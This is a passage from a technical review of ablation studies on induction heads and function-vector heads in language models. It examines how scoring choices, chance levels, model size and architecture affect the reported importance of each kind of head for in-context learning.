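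Wang did not select heads by FV score, so these are only candidate FV heads. The usual FV score is positive for heads that help and negative for heads that hinder, so ranking by it should exclude most cancellers. But a head's role can change with the task. When Wang removed the cancellers found on the hierarchical task from Pythia 410M, the score of the right answer on an antonym task fell by 1.56, so as a group they had been raising that score. A head with a high average FV score could also lower the right answer's score on some tasks.

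Yin and Steinhardt removed their induction heads as a single group, so the effects of helpful and harmful heads within it may have partly offset each other. This problem is more likely when heads are chosen by prefix-matching score, because the score doesn't measure whether a head's output helps. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* found that some heads with high prefix-matching scores harmed performance.

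## How the choice of score affects the result

Crosbie and Shutova reported that removing about ten of the strongest induction heads from Llama-3-8B lowered its ten-shot accuracy on SST-2, a dataset of film reviews, by 2.1 percentage points. They also reported the same drop as a loss of 113%.

### From 2 points to 113%

The larger figure refers to the gain from examples, which is few-shot accuracy minus zero-shot accuracy. The intact model scored 94.6% with ten examples and 92.4% with none, a gain of 2.2 points. After the ablation it scored 92.5% with examples and 92.8% without, a gain of −0.3. The relative change is

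$$\frac{-0.3 - 2.2}{2.2} \approx -1.136$$

which Crosbie and Shutova give as a decline of 113%. Any decline of more than 100% means that the ablated model did worse with examples than without them. Here the difference is tiny. SST-2's validation set contains 872 reviews, so the intact model's whole gain amounts to about 19 reviews and the ablated model's deficit to about three.

Examples may have brought no gain because the model already had 92.8% zero-shot accuracy, which left little room for improvement. Crosbie and Shutova suggested that the model might no longer be able to use examples effectively on this task. That is less likely, because the ablated model still scored well above chance in their own test with Foo and Bar as labels.

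The table compares this case with RTE, where examples help more, and with the Foo/Bar version of SST-2. All figures are for Llama-3-8B with the top 1% of induction heads removed. For the Foo/Bar version, the gain is measured from an assumed 50% accuracy without examples.

| | SST-2 | RTE | SST-2 with Foo/Bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-shot accuracy, intact | 94.6% | 79.4% | 94.0% |
| Ten-shot accuracy, ablated | 92.5% | 72.6% | 70.7% |
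| Points lost | 2.1 | 6.8 | 23.3 |
| Gain from examples, intact | 2.2 | 8.3 | 44.0 |
| Gain from examples, ablated | −0.3 | 5.4 | 20.7 |
| Change in the gain | −113% | −35% | −53% |

The loss on SST-2 is the smallest in points but the largest as a percentage of the gain. Other scores would also change how large the loss looks. The model lost about 2% of its original accuracy but made 39% more errors, because its error rate rose from 5.4% to 7.5%.

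### When a percentage of the gain is informative

Subtracting zero-shot accuracy from few-shot accuracy gives the gain from examples, which excludes damage that ablation also causes without examples. On RTE, more than half of the drop in ten-shot accuracy also occurred without examples, so the gain fell by only 2.9 points.

However, the gain from examples is the difference between accuracy with and without them, so a change in either accuracy can alter it. When Crosbie and Shutova removed 1% of Llama's heads at random, its accuracy on BoolQ fell from 79.6% to 77.1% with examples and from 77.8% to 71.9% without. The gain nearly tripled, from 1.8 points to 5.2, because accuracy fell more without examples than with them. This increase does not show that the ablation improved the model's ability to learn from the prompt.

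Dividing by a small gain then magnifies every error. If each accuracy has an independent standard error of $s$ points and the intact gain is $g$, the percentage has a standard error of at least roughly

$$\frac{\sqrt{2}\,s}{g} \times 100$$

With $s = 1$, the error in the percentage is 64 percentage points for SST-2, 17 for RTE and 6 for SUBJ, whose intact gain was 22.1 points. The real errors are not fully independent, since the model answers the same questions each time, but the percentage is still far less reliable for SST-2 than for SUBJ.

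The published accuracies show this instability. The table shows how Llama-3-8B's accuracy gain from ten examples changes when mean or zero ablation removes different numbers of induction heads.

| Task | Intact gain | Top 1%, mean | Top 1%, zeros | Top 3%, mean | Top 3%, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.8 points | −17% | −17% | −422% | −350% |
| SST-2 | 2.2 points | −113% | −64% | −68% | −55% |
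| RTE | 8.3 points | −35% | −19% | −83% | −92% |
| SUBJ | 22.1 points | −64% | −57% | −56% | −54% |

Replacing the heads' outputs with zeros reduces the reported 113% loss on SST-2 to 64%, and removing three times as many heads reduces it to 68%. On SUBJ, all four figures are within ten points of each other, so it is reasonable to say the model lost more than half of what it gained from examples. On BoolQ, ten-shot accuracy fell by almost ten points, but the reported −422% cannot be taken literally, because a model cannot lose four times what it learned from a prompt.

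Expressing ablation's effect as a percentage of the few-shot gain is informative when the intact model's gain is several times larger than its likely error. Test set size also matters. RTE's validation set has only 277 questions, so the 2.9-point fall in its gain amounts to about eight questions. For small gains, it is better to report the change in points along with both accuracies.

The wording of the prompt also affects the gain. Crosbie and Shutova used Positive and Negative as labels for SST-2 because Yes and No had led to poor zero-shot accuracy. With Yes and No, the intact model would probably have gained more from the ten examples, so the same loss in ten-shot accuracy from ablation would have been a smaller percentage of the gain.

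Conversely, dividing by the whole score can make a severe loss look mild. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* (2025) reports the effect of removing induction heads as a percentage change in a composite of several benchmarks, some scored by accuracy and others by exact match. Suppose such a composite averages a four-option test, on which a model scores 30%, and an open-ended task, on which it scores 10%. If an ablation destroyed all ability on both, the model would score about 25% on the first by guessing and 0% on the second. The composite would fall from 20% to 12.5%, a reported loss of only 37.5%.

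### What counts as a right answer

The studies also use different rules for deciding whether an answer is right:

| Study | When an answer counts as right | Expected score from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Crosbie and Shutova | The right label has a higher log probability than the other allowed labels | 50% with two labels, 25% with four |
| Yin and Steinhardt | The model predicts the correct output | Different for each task |
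| Halawi and colleagues | The right label is more probable than it usually is across the dataset | 50% with two labels, $1/k$ with $k$ labels |

Crosbie and Shutova compared only the allowed labels, so the large drops in accuracy they found on Foo/Bar tasks cannot come merely from the model failing to answer in the right format.

Yin and Steinhardt mostly used word tasks with no short list of allowed answers. When the task is to name a country's capital, a model that continues "Kenya" with "is a country in Africa" gets no credit, even if it assigns Nairobi a much higher probability than any other capital. Some of the accuracy lost when they removed FV heads may therefore come from failing to identify the kind of answer the prompt called for, not from losing the link between countries and capitals. Scoring the same predictions again with only capitals as options would separate these two failures.

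Halawi and colleagues corrected for a model's bias towards one label. On MRPC, which asks whether two sentences mean the same thing, the model tended to give "True" a higher probability than "False" for both classes of input. With two labels, they counted an answer as right if the correct label's probability was above that label's median over the dataset. With $k$ labels, the threshold was the $(k-1)/k$ quantile, so with four labels the probability had to be in the top quarter of that label's probabilities. This works only if the classes are balanced, which they ensured by sampling each label equally often.

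In an invented example with four reviews, an ablation shifts the model's predictions toward Positive. The table gives the probability of Positive, and the remaining probability goes to Negative.

| Review | Intact model | Ablated model |
|---|---|---|
| Positive review 1 | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Positive review 2 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Negative review 1 | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Negative review 2 | 0.30 | 0.55 |

If the more probable label counts as the answer, accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, because the ablated model answers Positive every time. Calibrated accuracy stays at 100%, because both positive reviews get a Positive probability above the ablated model's median of 0.75, and both negative reviews get a Negative probability above its median of 0.25. The ablated model can still tell the reviews apart, but it needs calibration to label them all correctly.

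In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, ablating Llama-3.1-8B caused a shift of this kind, and calibration might have recovered part of the lost recall. Calibration can also reduce noise. When Halawi and colleagues decoded GPT-J's answers from its earlier layers without calibration, the accuracies were much noisier and sometimes no better than the baseline.

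Their main result is the percentage reduction in the accuracy gap between prompts with correct and incorrect examples. On MRPC with randomly labelled examples, removing their five chosen heads reduced this gap by 116%, but removing five random heads also reduced it by 47%, probably because the gap was small to begin with. The gap can also shrink because the model becomes less accurate when given correct examples. On ETHOS with consistently wrong labels, the ablation narrowed the gap by 29% but also lowered accuracy with correct examples. The average reduction over all 14 datasets is less vulnerable to these problems than the figure for any single dataset.

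Partial credit is another option. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* scored its 19 few-shot tasks by F1, which combines the share of the model's words that are in the right answer (precision) with the share of the right answer's words that the model gives (recall):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

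If the right answer is "New Delhi" and the model outputs "Delhi", precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, while exact match is 0. An ablation that makes answers incomplete would therefore look less harmful under F1 than under exact match.

### Chance levels and ceilings

Similar losses in points can be different shares of a model's advantage over guessing. On the repetition task, Llama-3-8B lost about 32 points without its top induction heads, roughly three-quarters of its advantage. Pythia 6.9B lost about 30 points on Yin and Steinhardt's tasks without its FV heads, which would be only about 60% of its advantage if guessing scored zero. The true share is somewhat higher, because a few of those tasks have only a handful of possible answers and guesses are sometimes right. Yin and Steinhardt estimated the chance level for each task by drawing outputs at random from those already seen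 and counting how often they were right.

Chance accuracy can be higher than one divided by the number of labels. About 62% of BoolQ's validation questions have the answer yes, so a model that always gave the label for yes would score about 62%. With Foo and Bar as labels, InternLM2-20B scored 63.6% on BoolQ with the top 3% of its heads by prefix-matching score ablated. The model could have scored nearly as high without using the questions, even though 63.6% is well above 50%.

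Accuracy is a poor measure of how much a head contributes when the intact model already scores near 100%, because it can understate the damage from ablation. Ablating the top 1% of induction heads in Llama raised its error rate on word pairs from 0.6% to 3.8% with ten examples and from 16.9% to 27.9% with five. Accuracy fell by fewer points with ten examples, but errors rose more than sixfold, compared with about two-thirds with five. A model that strongly favours the right label can also lose much of that preference before any of its answers change.

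### Answers that appear in the examples

A model can get the right answer by copying the answer from an earlier example. In Crosbie and Shutova's tasks, copying is no more accurate than guessing, because the examples contain each label equally often.

Open-ended tasks are more vulnerable because a model can sometimes be right by repeating a common answer. If it is asked for a landmark's country, for example, several of the landmarks may be in Italy. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports that the ordinary model lost about a third of its accuracy on factual tasks when the right answer was kept out of the examples. Yin and Steinhardt write that the target output is "not part of the model's prompt". They presumably mean that the prompt ends before the answer, since in their extractive tasks the answer is one of the words in the query.

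If some answers did recur in their examples, this would strengthen their conclusion about induction heads, because copying would have been more useful than on a strictly open-ended task and removing the induction heads should have done more harm. Yet in their larger models, removing induction heads while sparing the top FV heads did about as little harm as removing random heads.

### Token-loss difference

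Results also depend on whether researchers measure few-shot accuracy or token-loss difference. Yin and Steinhardt found that token-loss difference, averaged over 10,000 ordinary texts, responded more to removing induction heads in most of their models, while few-shot accuracy responded more to removing FV heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* found the same split in three newer models. One reason is that equal damage to early and late predictions cancels out of the difference. When 9% of the heads were removed from that paper's conventionally trained 3-billion-parameter model, removing FV heads harmed prediction more than removing induction heads at nearly every position, but the harm soon levelled off. The harm from removing induction heads kept growing with position, which lowers the difference more even though the total damage is smaller. Token-loss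 difference can also improve when a model gets worse. Olsson and colleagues found that removing most other heads seemed to raise the score, apparently because a model that is bad at ordinary prediction has more to gain from context. A large effect of induction heads on token-loss difference is therefore not evidence that a model needs them for few-shot tasks, and a small effect on few-shot accuracy does not show that they are unimportant for predicting ordinary text.

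## Whether the result changes with model size and architecture

Yin and Steinhardt found that FV heads become more important relative to induction heads as models grow. Removing either kind had a similar effect on few-shot accuracy in Pythia 70M, their smallest model, but the difference between the two effects grew with model size. If this trend is general, results from small models don't reliably predict results from large ones, but the models also differ in ways other than size.

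### Other explanations for the size trend

A gap in percentage points can widen even if the relative importance of the two kinds of head stays the same. Suppose a model always loses 60% of its accuracy when its FV heads are removed and 10% when its induction heads are removed. A model that starts at 12%, roughly where Pythia 70M does, would lose 7.2 points and 1.2 points, a gap of six. A model that starts at 50%, like Pythia 6.9B, would lose 30 points and 5 points, a gap of 25. Even a six-point gap should be visible over 1,900 test prompts, so low accuracy probably can't explain the whole trend, unless much of the small model's 12% came from lucky guesses.

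The smallest model may also have no real FV heads. The top 2% of its heads is a single head, and its FV scores are very low. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the model may be too small for FV heads to emerge. If so, the heads they removed from it were just the ones with its highest FV scores, and the near-equality at 70 million parameters is weak evidence of how important real FV heads are.

Across the other models, FV scores show no clear trend with size. Pythia 1B and 1.4B have the highest maximum scores, while Llama 2 7B has very low scores even though removing its FV heads still hurts performance a lot. Prefix-matching scores are similar across sizes. Yin and Steinhardt acknowledge that neither score follows the trend they found by ablation, so higher FV scores do not explain why larger models depend more on FV heads.

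Head size may matter too. Each head in Pythia 1B works with vectors of 256 numbers, compared with 64 in Pythia 410M and 80 in Pythia 2.8B. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that FV heads are stronger when heads are large relative to the model.

Pythia 1B also stands out in Wang's experiments. Zeroing the writers' outputs damaged it far more than Pythia 410M or 1.4B on both families of tasks, so the damage did not rise steadily with size. However, all three models did poorly on these tasks even before the ablation.

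Token-loss difference gives the size trend some independent support. In models above 345 million parameters, removing induction heads affected this measure more than removing FV heads did, but the gap shrank as models grew. The low few-shot accuracy of small models cannot explain the shrinking gap, because token-loss difference does not depend on how many few-shot questions a model can answer.

### Tasks on which larger models still need induction heads

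Song and colleagues tested eight sizes of Pythia, from 36 million to 7 billion parameters, on inexact copying. The model sees a list of words in lower case and then the start of the same list in capitals:

```
bear snake fox poppy plate BEAR SNAKE FOX POPPY
```

Song and colleagues gave models lists of ten words and required them to produce the last two correctly. As more induction heads were removed, accuracy fell consistently in every model, including those above a billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt used seven of the same eight model sizes, so the choice of model family cannot explain why induction heads seemed useful in the first study and dispensable in the second.

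The most likely reason is the task, because the answer to an inexact copying problem is already in the prompt except for its capitalization. Song and colleagues did not exclude the top FV heads from the ablation, so some of the loss may have come from heads that are both induction heads and FV heads. Their graph also shows the number of heads removed rather than the percentage, and ten heads are 21% of the heads in Pythia 70M but only 1% in the largest Pythia. The experiment shows that larger models still depend on induction heads for this task, but not whether they depend on them more or less than small models do.

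The school maths problems in the same study allow a fairer comparison, because Song and colleagues removed the same share of heads from Llama 2 7B and Llama 2 70B. The larger model has five times as many heads, and they removed five times as many from it. The table gives accuracy in percent on the symbolised problems.

| Share of heads removed | Llama 2 7B, induction | Llama 2 7B, random | Llama 2 70B, induction | Llama 2 70B, random | Llama 3 70B, induction | Llama 3 70B, random |
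|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 29 | 87 | 87 | 96 | 96 |
| 1% | 23 | 27 | 68 | 81 | 96 | 96 |
| 2% | 10 | 25 | 53 | 80 | 95 | 97 |
| 3% | 8 | 19 | 51 | 80 | 61 | 98 |
| 4% | 6 | 20 | 29 | 78 | 40 | 97 |
| 5% | 8 | 16 | 10 | 76 | 51 | 94 |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was not clearly less dependent on induction heads than the 7-billion-parameter model. When 1% of heads were removed, each model lost more accuracy if those were induction heads than if they were random heads, and the difference was about 15% of the model's original accuracy. When more heads were removed, this difference was sometimes a larger share of original accuracy in the small model and sometimes in the large one.

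Llama 3 70B and Llama 2 70B have the same number of layers and heads, but ablating 2% of the heads had almost no effect on Llama 3 70B and lowered Llama 2 70B's score by 34 points. Models of the same size can therefore differ as much as models of different sizes.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, removed all the induction heads from three sizes of Qwen2.5. The models read random tokens arranged in short chunks that contained the same tokens in different orders. For example, "c" might be followed by "a" in the chunk `b c a` and by "b" in the chunk `c b a`. To predict the next token, a model must attend to earlier occurrences of the current token in the right kind of chunk.

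Without their induction heads, the models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance, while the 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect. Other heads may have compensated more in the largest model, since Saanum and colleagues also found heads outside the induction set that attended to the right chunk. This fits a mild version of the size trend, in which larger models have more ways to compensate, but the evidence comes from three models tested on sequences without solved examples.

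### Models that copy or repeat their layers

*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, published in October 2026, holds size roughly constant and changes how a model gets its depth. The main comparison uses a 3-billion-parameter design in three versions:

- The ordinary model has 36 separate layers throughout training.
- The grown model starts with four layers. At eight points during training, it gains copies of its middle four layers, which then train independently, until it also has 36.
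- The looped model runs ten layers, then a block of eight layers twice, then ten more. It performs 36 layers of computation with only 28 sets of weights, or about 2.45 billion parameters.

All three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. Each has 576 heads, counting each pass through a repeated head separately. The researchers used mean ablation with exclusion to remove 1%, 3%, 5%, 7%, 9%, 15% and 20% of the heads, or from 5 to 115 heads.

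They computed FV scores on 29 tasks and tested the ablations on 19 others, with ten examples per prompt and 100 queries per task. The 19 test tasks were:

- translating from English to German and from French to English
- naming a person's occupation or instrument, and the location of parks (two tasks)
- capitalising letters (three tasks)
- picking the first of five words, picking an animal or object from three, and finding an organisation's name
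- classifying news stories, a more abstract classification task, and the multiple-choice test CommonsenseQA
- four binding tasks

FV heads mattered more than induction heads for few-shot performance in all three models, but at the larger ablation fractions the grown and looped models depended more on induction heads than the ordinary model did. Predictions on ordinary text showed a similar difference. With 9% of heads removed, ablating induction heads harmed predictions late in the text more than ablating FV heads did in the grown and looped models, but not in the ordinary model.

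The few-shot test favours FV heads because the researchers replaced the heads' outputs only at the last position of the prompt and at each generated token. Every head therefore worked normally while the model processed the examples. FV scores measure what a head does at the last position, so this ablation removes exactly that contribution. If an induction head helps by passing information between examples earlier in the prompt, the ablation does not remove that contribution. In the test on ordinary text, the researchers replaced the outputs at every position, which may partly explain why induction heads looked more important there.

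Copying layers also copies their induction heads. The grown model's twelve strongest induction heads descend from four heads in the original four-layer network, and ten of the twelve descend from two. This might explain why its greater dependence on induction heads appeared only when the researchers removed many of them, since removing a few copies leaves others in place. The grown model also finished training with stronger induction heads and weaker FV heads than the ordinary model. Stronger induction heads cannot explain the looped model's greater dependence, though, because its top prefix-matching scores were close to the ordinary model's by the end of training.

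The researchers ran the same ablations on models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, but they present those results only as graphs and base their conclusion about induction heads on the 3-billion-parameter models. They note that the effect of removing FV heads, compared with the unablated model, varied with model size and type.

Even with exact figures, comparing these three sizes would not isolate the effect of scale. The 1.7-billion-parameter models were trained on different data from the 3-billion-parameter models, and on over four times as many tokens (about 419 billion). The ordinary 1.7-billion-parameter model scored slightly higher than the ordinary 3-billion-parameter one on an average of nine standard benchmarks (63.0% against 61.3%). Each model was also trained only once, so some differences between the three designs may be due to chance.

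### Models trained on extra copying

Training data can change how much a model depends on induction heads even when the architecture stays the same. *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough* compares models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, trained either on natural text alone or with added snippets in which 20 random tokens appear twice. The snippets made induction heads more active, but removing the top induction heads reduced few-shot scores by a larger percentage in the models trained only on natural text. The researchers infer that the extra copying spread induction over more heads, so the models depended less on the strongest ones.

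The study describes removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer, but its models have only 12 to 24 heads per layer, so 2% is less than half a head. If the researchers removed one head from every layer, they removed about 8% of all heads in the smallest model and 4% in the largest. Comparing those two models would then mix the effect of model size with the effect of removing a larger share of heads from the smaller one.

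### The range of models tested

Studies have ablated induction heads in models ten times as large as the largest model used to compare both kinds of head on the same few-shot tasks. The table lists the largest models for each type, or names the models where there are only a few.

| Type of model | Induction heads ablated | Both kinds compared on few-shot tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretrained models | Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B | Llama 2 7B |
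| Grown or looped models | 3 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
| Instruction-tuned models | Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B | None found |
| Reasoning models | None found | None found |
| Mixture-of-experts models | None found | None found |

The ordinary models include the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, InternLM2, Mistral, Falcon, OLMo, Gemma, Qwen and Yi families. The OPT-66B experiment was different because it removed the least important heads first.

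For instruction-tuned models, the few-shot evidence comes from the list-copying task in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*. Tuning had no consistent effect on how much the models depended on induction heads. Removing 25 induction heads from Qwen2.5-7B lowered the probability of continuing a list correctly from 0.97 to 0.57 in the base version but only to 0.91 in the tuned one. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing 50 induction heads had a larger effect on the tuned version, where the probability fell to 0.28, compared with 0.64 in the base version. The study did not ablate FV heads.

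Studies of reasoning have ablated other kinds of head. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) describes setting five to ten heads to zero in two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B and 7B, but those heads had emerged during post-training. *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models* (2026) reports ablations in the 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter base versions of Qwen3, released in 2025. The heads it ranks highest seem to combine information, and removing them first lowered reasoning accuracy faster than removing random heads. It is unclear whether they overlap with induction heads or FV heads.

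As of December 2026, no study appears to have removed both induction heads and FV heads from a major model released in 2025 or 2026 and measured few-shot accuracy. The October 2026 comparison of ordinary, grown and looped models comes closest. Its 3-billion-parameter design follows SmolLM3, a 2025 model, but the researchers trained their own versions. Saanum and colleagues report reproducing their findings in SmolLM3-3B itself and in Qwen3-0.6B, but they used synthetic sequences and did not test FV heads.

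There also appears to be no such study of mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters. In most of these models the experts replace the multilayer perceptrons and leave the attention heads in place, so researchers could run the same ablations on them.
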